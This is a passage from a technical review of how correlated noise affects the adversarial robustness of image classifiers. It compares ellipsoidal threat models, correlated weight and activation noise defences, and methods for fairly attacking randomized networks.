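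*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) shows that Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 also causes errors, but this noise is white. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) compares several noises on a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements. On average, the model failed in 48% of tasks under Gaussian noise, 83% under speckle noise and 85% under salt-and-pepper noise, which replaces scattered pixels with black or white. The paper attributes the difference to localized, high-frequency variation. In their standard forms, however, all three noises are independent between pixels, and Gaussian noise has the same share of its power at high frequencies as the other two. The difference is more likely due to the strength of the noises or the distribution of their individual pixel values.

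None of these newer results compares random noises of equal size but different correlations. The older experiments therefore remain the best evidence on this, and it is still unknown whether the gap has shrunk in current models.

### What counts as equal size

Co and colleagues matched noises by ℓ∞ norm, and Yin and colleagues matched them by ℓ2 norm. The choice of norm does not create the gap in the procedural-noise experiment. Random signs of ±16 have the greatest ℓ2 length that the ℓ∞ limit allows. If the values of a Perlin pattern are spread evenly over the cycle of its sine function, its ℓ2 length is about 71% of that. Matching by ℓ2 would therefore make the Perlin patterns about 1.4 times stronger and probably widen the gap.

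Matching Gaussian noise by ℓ∞ norm makes the structured noise stronger than matching by ℓ2 norm does. On a 224 × 224 colour image, the largest of 150,528 independent values is typically about 4.5 standard deviations from zero. If the noise instead takes one value per colour in each 8 × 8 block, the largest of the 2,352 independent values is typically about 3.5 standard deviations from zero. Scaling both to the same maximum therefore makes the block noise about 1.3 times as strong as it would be at equal ℓ2 norm. For single waves, the choice of norm hardly matters, because the peak of almost every wave is about √2 times its root-mean-square value.

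These factors are modest, but so are some of the differences between types of noise. Rusak and colleagues strengthened white noise until a ResNet-50 misclassified each image, which took a median ℓ2 length of 39. Yin and colleagues reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy to below 30% with single waves whose length over all three colours was about 27. The most harmful waves are therefore more than 1.4 times as effective as white noise of the same length, though the comparison uses two separately trained networks and the worst of many waves.

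Matching the noises by visibility would probably narrow the gap. Co and colleagues acknowledge that low-frequency patterns are easier to see than high-frequency ones with the same norm, so a fair comparison by eye would have to weaken the low-frequency patterns. Neither their experiment nor that of Yin and colleagues asked people to match the noises. The results of Yan and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the patterns could be weakened without closing the gap. Their Simplex and Worley patterns were limited to about three quarters of the amplitude that Co and colleagues allowed, but caused 49% to 63% errors on Inception v3, compared with 27% for random signs at full amplitude. Weakening the patterns by more than a quarter might close the gap, and the reduction needed to match visibility would probably differ from pattern to pattern.

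Mintun and colleagues used a fourth kind of matching, choosing severities so that an ordinary network had about the same average error on the new benchmark as on the old one. This is sensible for comparing training methods, but it cannot show which noise is more harmful, because they set the average error in advance.

Matching noises in size and visibility would still not isolate the effect of correlation. Rusak and colleagues trained a small network to generate the most harmful noise it could while treating every pixel position independently, which rules out spatial correlation. The median noise length needed to cause an error still fell from 39 for Gaussian noise to 16, a factor of 2.4. The generator could correlate the three colours at a pixel, but for a linear classifier and zero-mean noise that can account for a factor of at most √3, or about 1.7. The rest must come from the distribution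 of individual values, a non-zero mean or the classifier's nonlinear response. Gaussian and uniform noise, by contrast, caused errors at almost identical median lengths, 39.0 and 39.1.

Procedural textures differ from white noise in all of these respects, while filtered Gaussian noise differs mainly in correlation. Searching for a minimum length also avoids having to choose one strength at which to compare noises. Rusak and colleagues report this minimum only for noise that is independent between pixels. Repeating the search with filtered Gaussian noise would directly measure how correlation changes the tolerance that Franceschi and colleagues calculated.

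## Experiments that train with correlated noise or ellipsoidal threat models

During training, a covariance matrix can define either the ellipsoid an adversary searches for harmful changes to the inputs or the correlated noise added to the network's weights or activations. Structured gradient regularization and S²O use neither, since they only add a penalty to the loss.

### Adversarial training inside an ellipsoid

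In adversarial training, an attack changes each training input to raise the loss, and the network learns from the changed input. Erdemir and colleagues replace the usual ball of allowed changes δ with the set ‖Ωδ‖₂ ≤ ε, where the matrix Ω determines the shape. At each iteration, the attack takes a step along the gradient of the loss. If the new δ lies outside the set, the attack multiplies it by ε/‖Ωδ‖₂, which shortens δ without changing its direction.

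They compare three kinds of shape with the ball:

- Mahalanobis ellipsoids, where ΩᵀΩ = Σ⁻¹. Here Σ is the covariance of the whole training set, or of only the class that the attacker wants to imitate, such as harmless files.
- Diagonal shapes that allow larger changes to more important features. They measure importance by a feature's correlation with the label or by its Shapley value, which divides a model's output among its features.
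- A mask that lets the attack change only the features that known attacks can affect.

Choosing Σ⁻¹ over Σ in the norm is an assumption about the directions in which attackers can perturb inputs most. Under the tilted two-pixel covariance and a budget of 1, the Σ⁻¹ ellipse has semi-axes of 1.34 along the sum of the pixels and 0.45 along their difference. With Σ, they would be 0.75 and 2.24. Erdemir and colleagues want perturbed inputs to look like real ones. Σ⁻¹ suits that goal because, under a Gaussian with the data's covariance, the log-density drops from its peak by half the perturbation's squared Mahalanobis norm, which is defined with Σ⁻¹.

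But the two-Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues suggests that a Euclidean adversary can do much of its damage along low-variance directions, where the Σ⁻¹ ellipsoid allows little movement. Training with this ellipsoid is therefore suited to defending against attackers who have to preserve the correlations in the data, and may give less protection against attackers who can break those correlations.

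The printed method departs from this ellipsoid in two ways. Erdemir and colleagues factor Σ⁻¹ as UᵀU and then set Ω = Uᵀ. This gives the intended shape if U is symmetric, but generally not if U is triangular. For the tilted covariance, a triangular U would produce an ellipse corresponding to variances of 0.36 and 1.64, when both should be 1.

The other departure is the rescaling step, which finds the closest allowed point for a ball but not for an ellipsoid. If the loss is linear, the attack's perturbation ends up pointing along the gradient g, although the worst perturbation in the ellipsoid points along Σg. For a classifier that uses only pixel 1, the attack achieves 60% of the worst-case effect under the tilted covariance. To the extent that a network is locally linear, the ellipsoid affects how far each training input moves more than it affects the direction.

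They tested fully connected networks on Windows malware (2,381 features), credit applications (12 features after preprocessing) and Twitter spam (31 features). The table gives the percentage of attacks that each network withstood. The lengths are the training perturbations' average Euclidean lengths, which they kept roughly equal between methods.

| Task and length | Ball | Ellipsoid, all data | Ellipsoid, target class | Diagonal, label correlation | Diagonal, Shapley |
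|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, 6.7 | 86.3 | 87.7 | 89.0 | 88.2 | 88.3 |
| Credit, 0.5 | 68.0 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 69.4 | 69.7 |
| Spam, 0.3 | 58.3 | 69.4 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 66.5 |
| Spam, 0.7 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 89.1 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| Spam, 1 | 87.3 | 93.3 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 91.4 |

Erdemir and colleagues scale every feature to unit variance before training, so the covariance of the whole training set is a correlation matrix. Its ellipsoid therefore differs from the ball only through correlation, if the code uses a symmetric U. This ellipsoid did better than the ball at every length they tried, by 0.2 to 11 percentage points. But the diagonal shapes, which ignore correlations between features, did about as well. The credit figures also come from only 155 adversarial examples, so a difference of one point is one or two examples.

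On malware, the mask did best at nearly every length, scoring 92.0% at length 6.7 and 95.8% at length 25. Knowing which features an attacker could change helped more than knowing how the features vary together. On a separate set of PDF files, an attack that adds, removes and swaps objects within a file failed against 92.9% of samples after training with the target-class ellipsoid, 87.4% after training with the ball and 11.1% after ordinary training.

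The main test attacks did not have the same shape as the training ellipsoids. The Windows malware attacks added bytes to real files, sometimes text from a licence agreement, and affected only three groups of features. The credit attack weighted features by their correlation with the label, so it resembled one of the diagonal training shapes, but training with that shape was not consistently the best defence. The spam attack had a Euclidean limit, which if anything favoured training with the ball.

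Erdemir and colleagues also attacked the spam detectors with ordinary PGD inside a ball. The network trained with a ball at length 0.3 withstood 30.5% of attacks of size 0.5, and the one trained with the target-class ellipsoid at the same average length withstood 61.8%. Ellipsoid training therefore gave more robustness even to the kind of attack used in ball training. But the training perturbations were matched only in average length, and an ellipsoid can give some inputs much longer perturbations than others.

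Also capping the Euclidean length of every training perturbation lowered the figure to 47.9%, so the long perturbations seem to account for almost half of the advantage. Simply training with a larger ball, of radius 0.5, raised the figure to 88.0%. In this range, the size of the set of allowed training perturbations mattered far more than its shape.

They also used a linear-programming method with ε = 0.3 to certify the ball-trained spam detector, and succeeded on 35% of samples for the ball and 80% for the ellipsoid. The higher figure does not show greater robustness, because the ellipsoid excludes some perturbations that the ball contains. Their theorem for randomized smoothing uses quantiles of a χ distribution, although the derivation leads to Gaussian quantiles. With 31 features, this makes the certified radius about a quarter too small, so the certificate is valid but weaker than it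 could be.

### Correlated noise on the weights

Parametric noise injection (PNI) adds independent Gaussian noise inside a network and learns the strength of the noise during adversarial training. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, extend it to correlated noise with covariance

Σ = Λ + VVᵀ,

where Λ is diagonal and V has one row per weight and only a few columns, usually five. Each column is a pattern of weights that rise and fall together. The network learns both matrices, and V needs only five numbers per weight, so the method never has to store the full covariance.

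The table compares the two kinds of weight noise. The attack is PGD with as many steps as in training, 7 for ResNet-20 and 10 for the WideResNet.

| Network and dataset | Noise | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Independent | 82.8% | 46.1% |
| | Correlated | 78.5% | 48.8% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | Independent | 84.6% | 53.3% |
| | Correlated | 84.4% | 55.8% |
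| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-100 | Independent | 54.0% | 23.7% |
| | Correlated | 53.7% | 25.0% |

The gains are small but larger than the variation between runs. They can't be attributed to correlation alone, because VVᵀ also adds to the diagonal of Σ and nothing holds the total variance constant. The ResNet-20 trained with correlated noise lost 4.4 points of clean accuracy, which is consistent with stronger noise. Using too many columns in V lowered accuracy under attack, probably because of the extra parameters.

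With correlated noise, accuracy under PGD fell to about 33% when Zheltonozhskii and colleagues ran the attack for many more steps. They do not report the same test for independent noise, so the advantage of correlated noise may not hold under a stronger attack. Against a black-box attack, which uses only the network's outputs, accuracy was 48.9% with correlated noise and 47.2% with independent noise. Against attacks transferred from another trained network, accuracy was 54.1% with correlated noise and 54.6% with independent noise, while ordinary adversarial training did better than both at 58.8%.

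### Noise aligned with the classifier

Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2020), in *Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, add noise only to the last hidden layer, just before a linear classifier with weights w. The flip-probability formula for linear classifiers therefore applies. If the noiseless score favours the correct class by m, the network errs with probability Φ(−m/s), where s = √(wᵀΣw). An attack can lower m by at most some amount Δ. Since Φ never rises faster than 1/√(2π) per unit, the attack raises the error probability by at most

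Δ / √(2π wᵀΣw).

The bound shrinks as wᵀΣw grows, so the training loss decreases as the sum of ln(wᵀΣw) over the classes increases. A penalty on the size of the weights and the covariance keeps them from growing without limit.

For a linear classifier under an ℓ2 attack of size ε, Δ is ε‖w‖ and the bound becomes ε/√(2π) times ‖w‖/‖√Σw‖, where the second factor is the tolerance ratio of Franceschi and colleagues. Weight-covariance alignment (WCA) therefore favors the noise that a classifier tolerates least. Good smoothing noise, by contrast, varies little along the direction to the boundary.

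The reason is that the bound limits the gap between clean and attacked error, and noise can close that gap by raising the clean error. Take an input with m = 1 and an attack with Δ = 2:

| Noise along w (s) | Clean error | Error under attack | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 97.7% | 160 points |
| 2 | 30.9% | 69.1% | 40 points |
| 10 | 46.0% | 54.0% | 8 points |

If an attack defeats the noiseless classifier, this noise cannot reduce the error under attack below 50%, whatever its covariance. Any larger benefit must come from how training with noise changes the network, or from the noise interfering with the attack.

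In the experiments, the network trained with correlated noise was far more accurate under attack than one trained with axis-aligned noise, which Eustratiadis and colleagues call isotropic. The attack was 10-step PGD with gradients averaged over 50 noise draws.

| Dataset | No defence | Axis-aligned noise | Correlated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.9% | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.2% | 21.8% | 42.7% |
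| SVHN (house numbers) | 23.5% | 40.1% | 85.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 12.0% | 37.2% | 48.5% |

Clean accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 points between the two kinds of noise. The comparison includes a diagonal control but does not match total variance, and the amount of noise seems to matter. Replacing the penalty with hard limits on the weights and the covariance lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 71.4% to 53.2%, which is below the accuracy of axis-aligned noise with the penalty.

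There is also reason to doubt that correlation itself causes the accuracy gap. Rotating the last hidden layer turns correlated noise into axis-aligned noise. If no nonlinearity follows that layer, the network can absorb the rotation into the weights on either side without changing its outputs, the length of w or the total variance. Every network with correlated noise would then have an equivalent network with axis-aligned noise, and the gap would come from how easily training finds a good solution.

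A further experiment shows that the noise matters little after training. Because the final layer is linear, averaging its outputs over 10 draws is the same as using one draw with a tenth of the variance. This averaging reduced accuracy under PGD only from 71.4% to 68.8%.

Under PGD with 100 random restarts, accuracy fell suspiciously little, from 73.2% for changes of 1/255 to 69.7% for changes of 16/255, so the attack may have been stuck. Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients, reduced accuracy at 8/255 to 49.0%, compared with 71.2% for PGD.

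Eustratiadis and colleagues themselves list a black-box attack that beats a white-box one as a warning sign of misleading gradients, but they checked this against attacks that change only a few pixels. (Square Attack queries the network many times, so some of its successes may be lucky noise draws.)

### Attacking a randomized network fairly

A noisy network gives a different gradient on every run. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes the standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT). At every step, the attack averages the gradient over many noise draws to estimate the gradient of the average output.

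The number of draws this takes depends on the noise covariance Σ. For small noise z, the gradient is roughly g + Kz, where K describes how the gradient changes with the noise. The average gradient over n draws then has error covariance KΣKᵀ/n. With the same number of draws, an attack can therefore be weaker against one noise shape than another, even at equal total variance.

In *How Sampling Impacts the Robustness of Stochastic Neural Networks*, Däubener and Fischer (2022) link robustness against such attacks to high gradient variance and a short average gradient. They also explain why extra draws strengthen an attack but cannot fully remove the effect of randomness. A fair comparison of covariances would increase the number of draws for each until accuracy stops falling.

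Averaging over noise gives a better gradient at one input but provides no information about the loss nearby. In *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022) also average over 16 slightly shifted copies of the image, with 16 noise draws for each. They retrained WCA and three other noise defences and attacked them with 100 steps of PGD, with and without the shifted copies.

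| Defence | Noise | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, smoothed | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | Isotropic | 31.4% | 13.7% | 10.1% | 9.4% |
| Learn2Perturb | Axis-aligned | 20.5% | 18.2% | 18.4% | 10.3% |
| SE-SNN | Axis-aligned | 13.9% | 12.5% | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| WCA | Correlated | 58.6% | 37.6% | 39.0% | 10.8% |

WCA lost 21 points on CIFAR-10 and 28 on CIFAR-100. It still has a clear lead on CIFAR-10, but its lead on CIFAR-100 has almost disappeared. These defences differ in much more than their covariance, including where they add noise and whether they use adversarial training. The re-evaluation does not repeat the smoothed attack on WCA with axis-aligned noise, which would be the most informative test.

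Another check, recommended by Carlini and colleagues, is to fix one noise draw, confirm that the attack then succeeds, and gradually restore the randomness. For WCA with two classes, an even simpler attack is to ignore the noise, because WCA's own proof shows that the perturbation that most reduces the noiseless margin is also the worst one for the noisy network, whatever the covariance.

In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) made three randomized defences deterministic by reusing the same noise for every prediction. Randomized smoothing was equally robust in both versions once it used about five noisy copies, and a defence based on an energy model hardly changed. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, fell from 88% to 67% with one fixed draw. Alternating between two fixed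 draws gave 83%, and the difference disappeared with three. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the deterministic parts of these defences.

An evaluator also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. A network that is right on 95% of noise draws will sometimes fail by chance, and *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that such a failure shouldn't count if the averaged prediction is correct. This is reasonable if the deployed system averages many draws. WCA uses only one by default, so an attacker who can resubmit the same image can keep trying until the network misclassifies it. With 95% accuracy per draw, the network survives 20 independent attempts with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Lucas and colleagues call this the nag factor.

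Measured robustness still depends greatly on the choice of attack. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) add independent noise to each pixel and then apply a filter that smooths an image but keeps its edges. For one adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under standard AutoAttack from 58.3% to 67.2%. Under the version of AutoAttack that averages over noise, accuracy was 62.4%, so less than half of the gain remained.

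The filter makes the noise correlated before it reaches the network. In a smaller test, filtering after adding the noise worked better than filtering before adding it (18.9% against 15.1% under an averaged attack). But filtering afterwards also weakens the noise, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of correlation.

### Noise fitted to changes in the activations

*Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, by Preble and colleagues, has the experiment closest to a direct comparison. They ran clean and modified versions of the training images through a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, then computed the covariance of the changes in one layer's activations between the two versions. The modification could be an attack, such as AutoPGD, or a transformation such as blur or rotation.

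They then added Gaussian noise to that layer, froze the layers up to that point and retrained the later ones on clean images. The noise covariance was the full matrix, only its diagonal, or a multiple of the identity matrix, all scaled to the same trace. Unless stated otherwise, they tested with the same modification, at the same strength, that they had used to obtain the covariance. The table gives accuracy with noise on the second convolutional layer, averaged over 10 runs.

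| Test | Full covariance | Diagonal | Identity | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPGD, ε = 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Single-step gradient attack, ε = 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Square Attack, ε = 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.06 |
| Motion blur | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Rotation | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Random obstruction | 0.78 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Contrast | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
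| Added Gaussian noise | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Elastic distortion | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

For a weaker AutoPGD attack, with ε = 0.10, the figures were 0.54 for full covariance, 0.37 for diagonal and 0.26 for identity. (The paper's text also gives 0.55 for full covariance at ε = 0.166, but the table of results has 0.33 at almost the same strength, so the higher figure probably belongs to ε = 0.10.)

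The results for blur, rotation and obstruction are the strongest evidence here that correlation matters. Correlated noise more than doubled accuracy against blur, while diagonal noise, with the same variance in every unit up to a common scale, did no better than no noise. Blur does not adapt to the network, so this improvement cannot come from randomness misleading an attacker.

Noise fitted to one natural modification, such as blur or rotation, helped with that modification but gave little or no protection against most others. Brightness and snow were partly interchangeable, as were Gaussian and impulse noise. The method therefore needs examples of the disturbance in advance, and someone who has those could also train on them directly. Preble and colleagues tested this alternative only for attacks, where adversarial training reached 0.74 against PGD at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.57 for correlated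 noise.

The evidence that correlation helps is weaker for attacks. With noise on the first layer and ε = 0.10, diagonal noise did best, at 0.56, compared with 0.49 for full covariance and 0.50 for identity. Diagonal noise also did better against weak attacks. Full covariance led diagonal noise by 25 points under AutoPGD but only 4 under Square Attack. Preble and colleagues do not describe averaging the attacks over the noise, so part of the 25-point lead could come from gradients that are harder to follow under one covariance than another. Square Attack uses no gradients, although noise can disrupt its search too.

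Noise fitted to one gradient-based attack worked almost equally well against the others, whereas noise fitted to natural modifications did not transfer well. Noise fitted to images with added Gaussian noise also worked almost equally well against the attacks. Under AutoPGD, it scored 0.69 at ε = 0.04, compared with 0.72 for noise fitted to AutoPGD itself, and 0.33 at ε = 0.18, compared with 0.25.

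This last result means that whether noise is "correlated" depends on the layer. For small disturbances, isotropic noise on the image adds noise with covariance σ²JJᵀ to a layer's activations, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the activations with respect to the pixels. That noise is correlated because each pixel affects many units. Noise with a fitted full covariance may therefore protect against attacks partly because it resembles the effect of isotropic input noise on that layer. Consistent with this, isotropic Gaussian augmentation of the images generally protected better against weak and moderate attacks, though full covariance noise on the second layer did better against strong ones. Combining the two noticeably reduced the advantage of correlated over unstructured noise.

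Raising the noise variance per unit from 0.5 to 2 increased accuracy under AutoPGD at ε = 0.10 from 0.45 to 0.55, but lowered it under moderate motion blur from 0.70 to 0.64. More noise also reduced clean accuracy. Preble and colleagues take this as a sign that their covariance is not ideal, since noise should vary least in the directions that separate the classes. WCA instead encourages noise in those directions.

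The only larger test used a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, with noise after the first block. Full covariance improved accuracy significantly over four runs at the best noise strength for each of two PGD budgets. The test did not cover other layers or natural modifications.

### Which comparisons isolate correlation

To isolate the effect of correlation, an experiment needs a control with the same variances but no correlation. The table compares the four designs. Its last column gives the range of differences, in percentage points, between the correlated and control versions in the results above.

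| Experiment | Uncorrelated control | Size matched | Attack averaged over noise | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdemir and colleagues, training attacks | Ball, standardized features | Average length | Not needed | 0.2 to 11 |
| Zheltonozhskii and colleagues, weights | Diagonal | No | Not described | 1.4 to 2.7 under PGD |
| Eustratiadis and colleagues, last hidden layer | Diagonal | No | Yes | 11 to 46 |
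| Preble and colleagues, activations | Diagonal | Total variance | Not described | −7 to 35 |

The largest gains come from a design that does not hold total variance fixed, which is a reason to distrust their size. Among the experiments with injected noise, only Preble and colleagues both include a diagonal control and keep total variance equal. Erdemir and colleagues come close to this for threat models, but their rescaling step and the variation in perturbation length make the comparison less clear.

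Two noises with equal variances can still differ in how elongated they are. The eigenvalues of a covariance matrix are always at least as unequal as its diagonal entries, so the full version concentrates more of its variance in a few directions than the diagonal version does. The gain could come from that concentration, regardless of which directions they are. For natural modifications, the poor transfer is evidence against this, because noise fitted to the wrong modification was also correlated and had the same total variance, but usually didn't help. The attack covariances were too interchangeable to provide the same check. A better control for attacks would keep the fitted eigenvalues, point the axes in random directions and average the attack's gradients over the noise.
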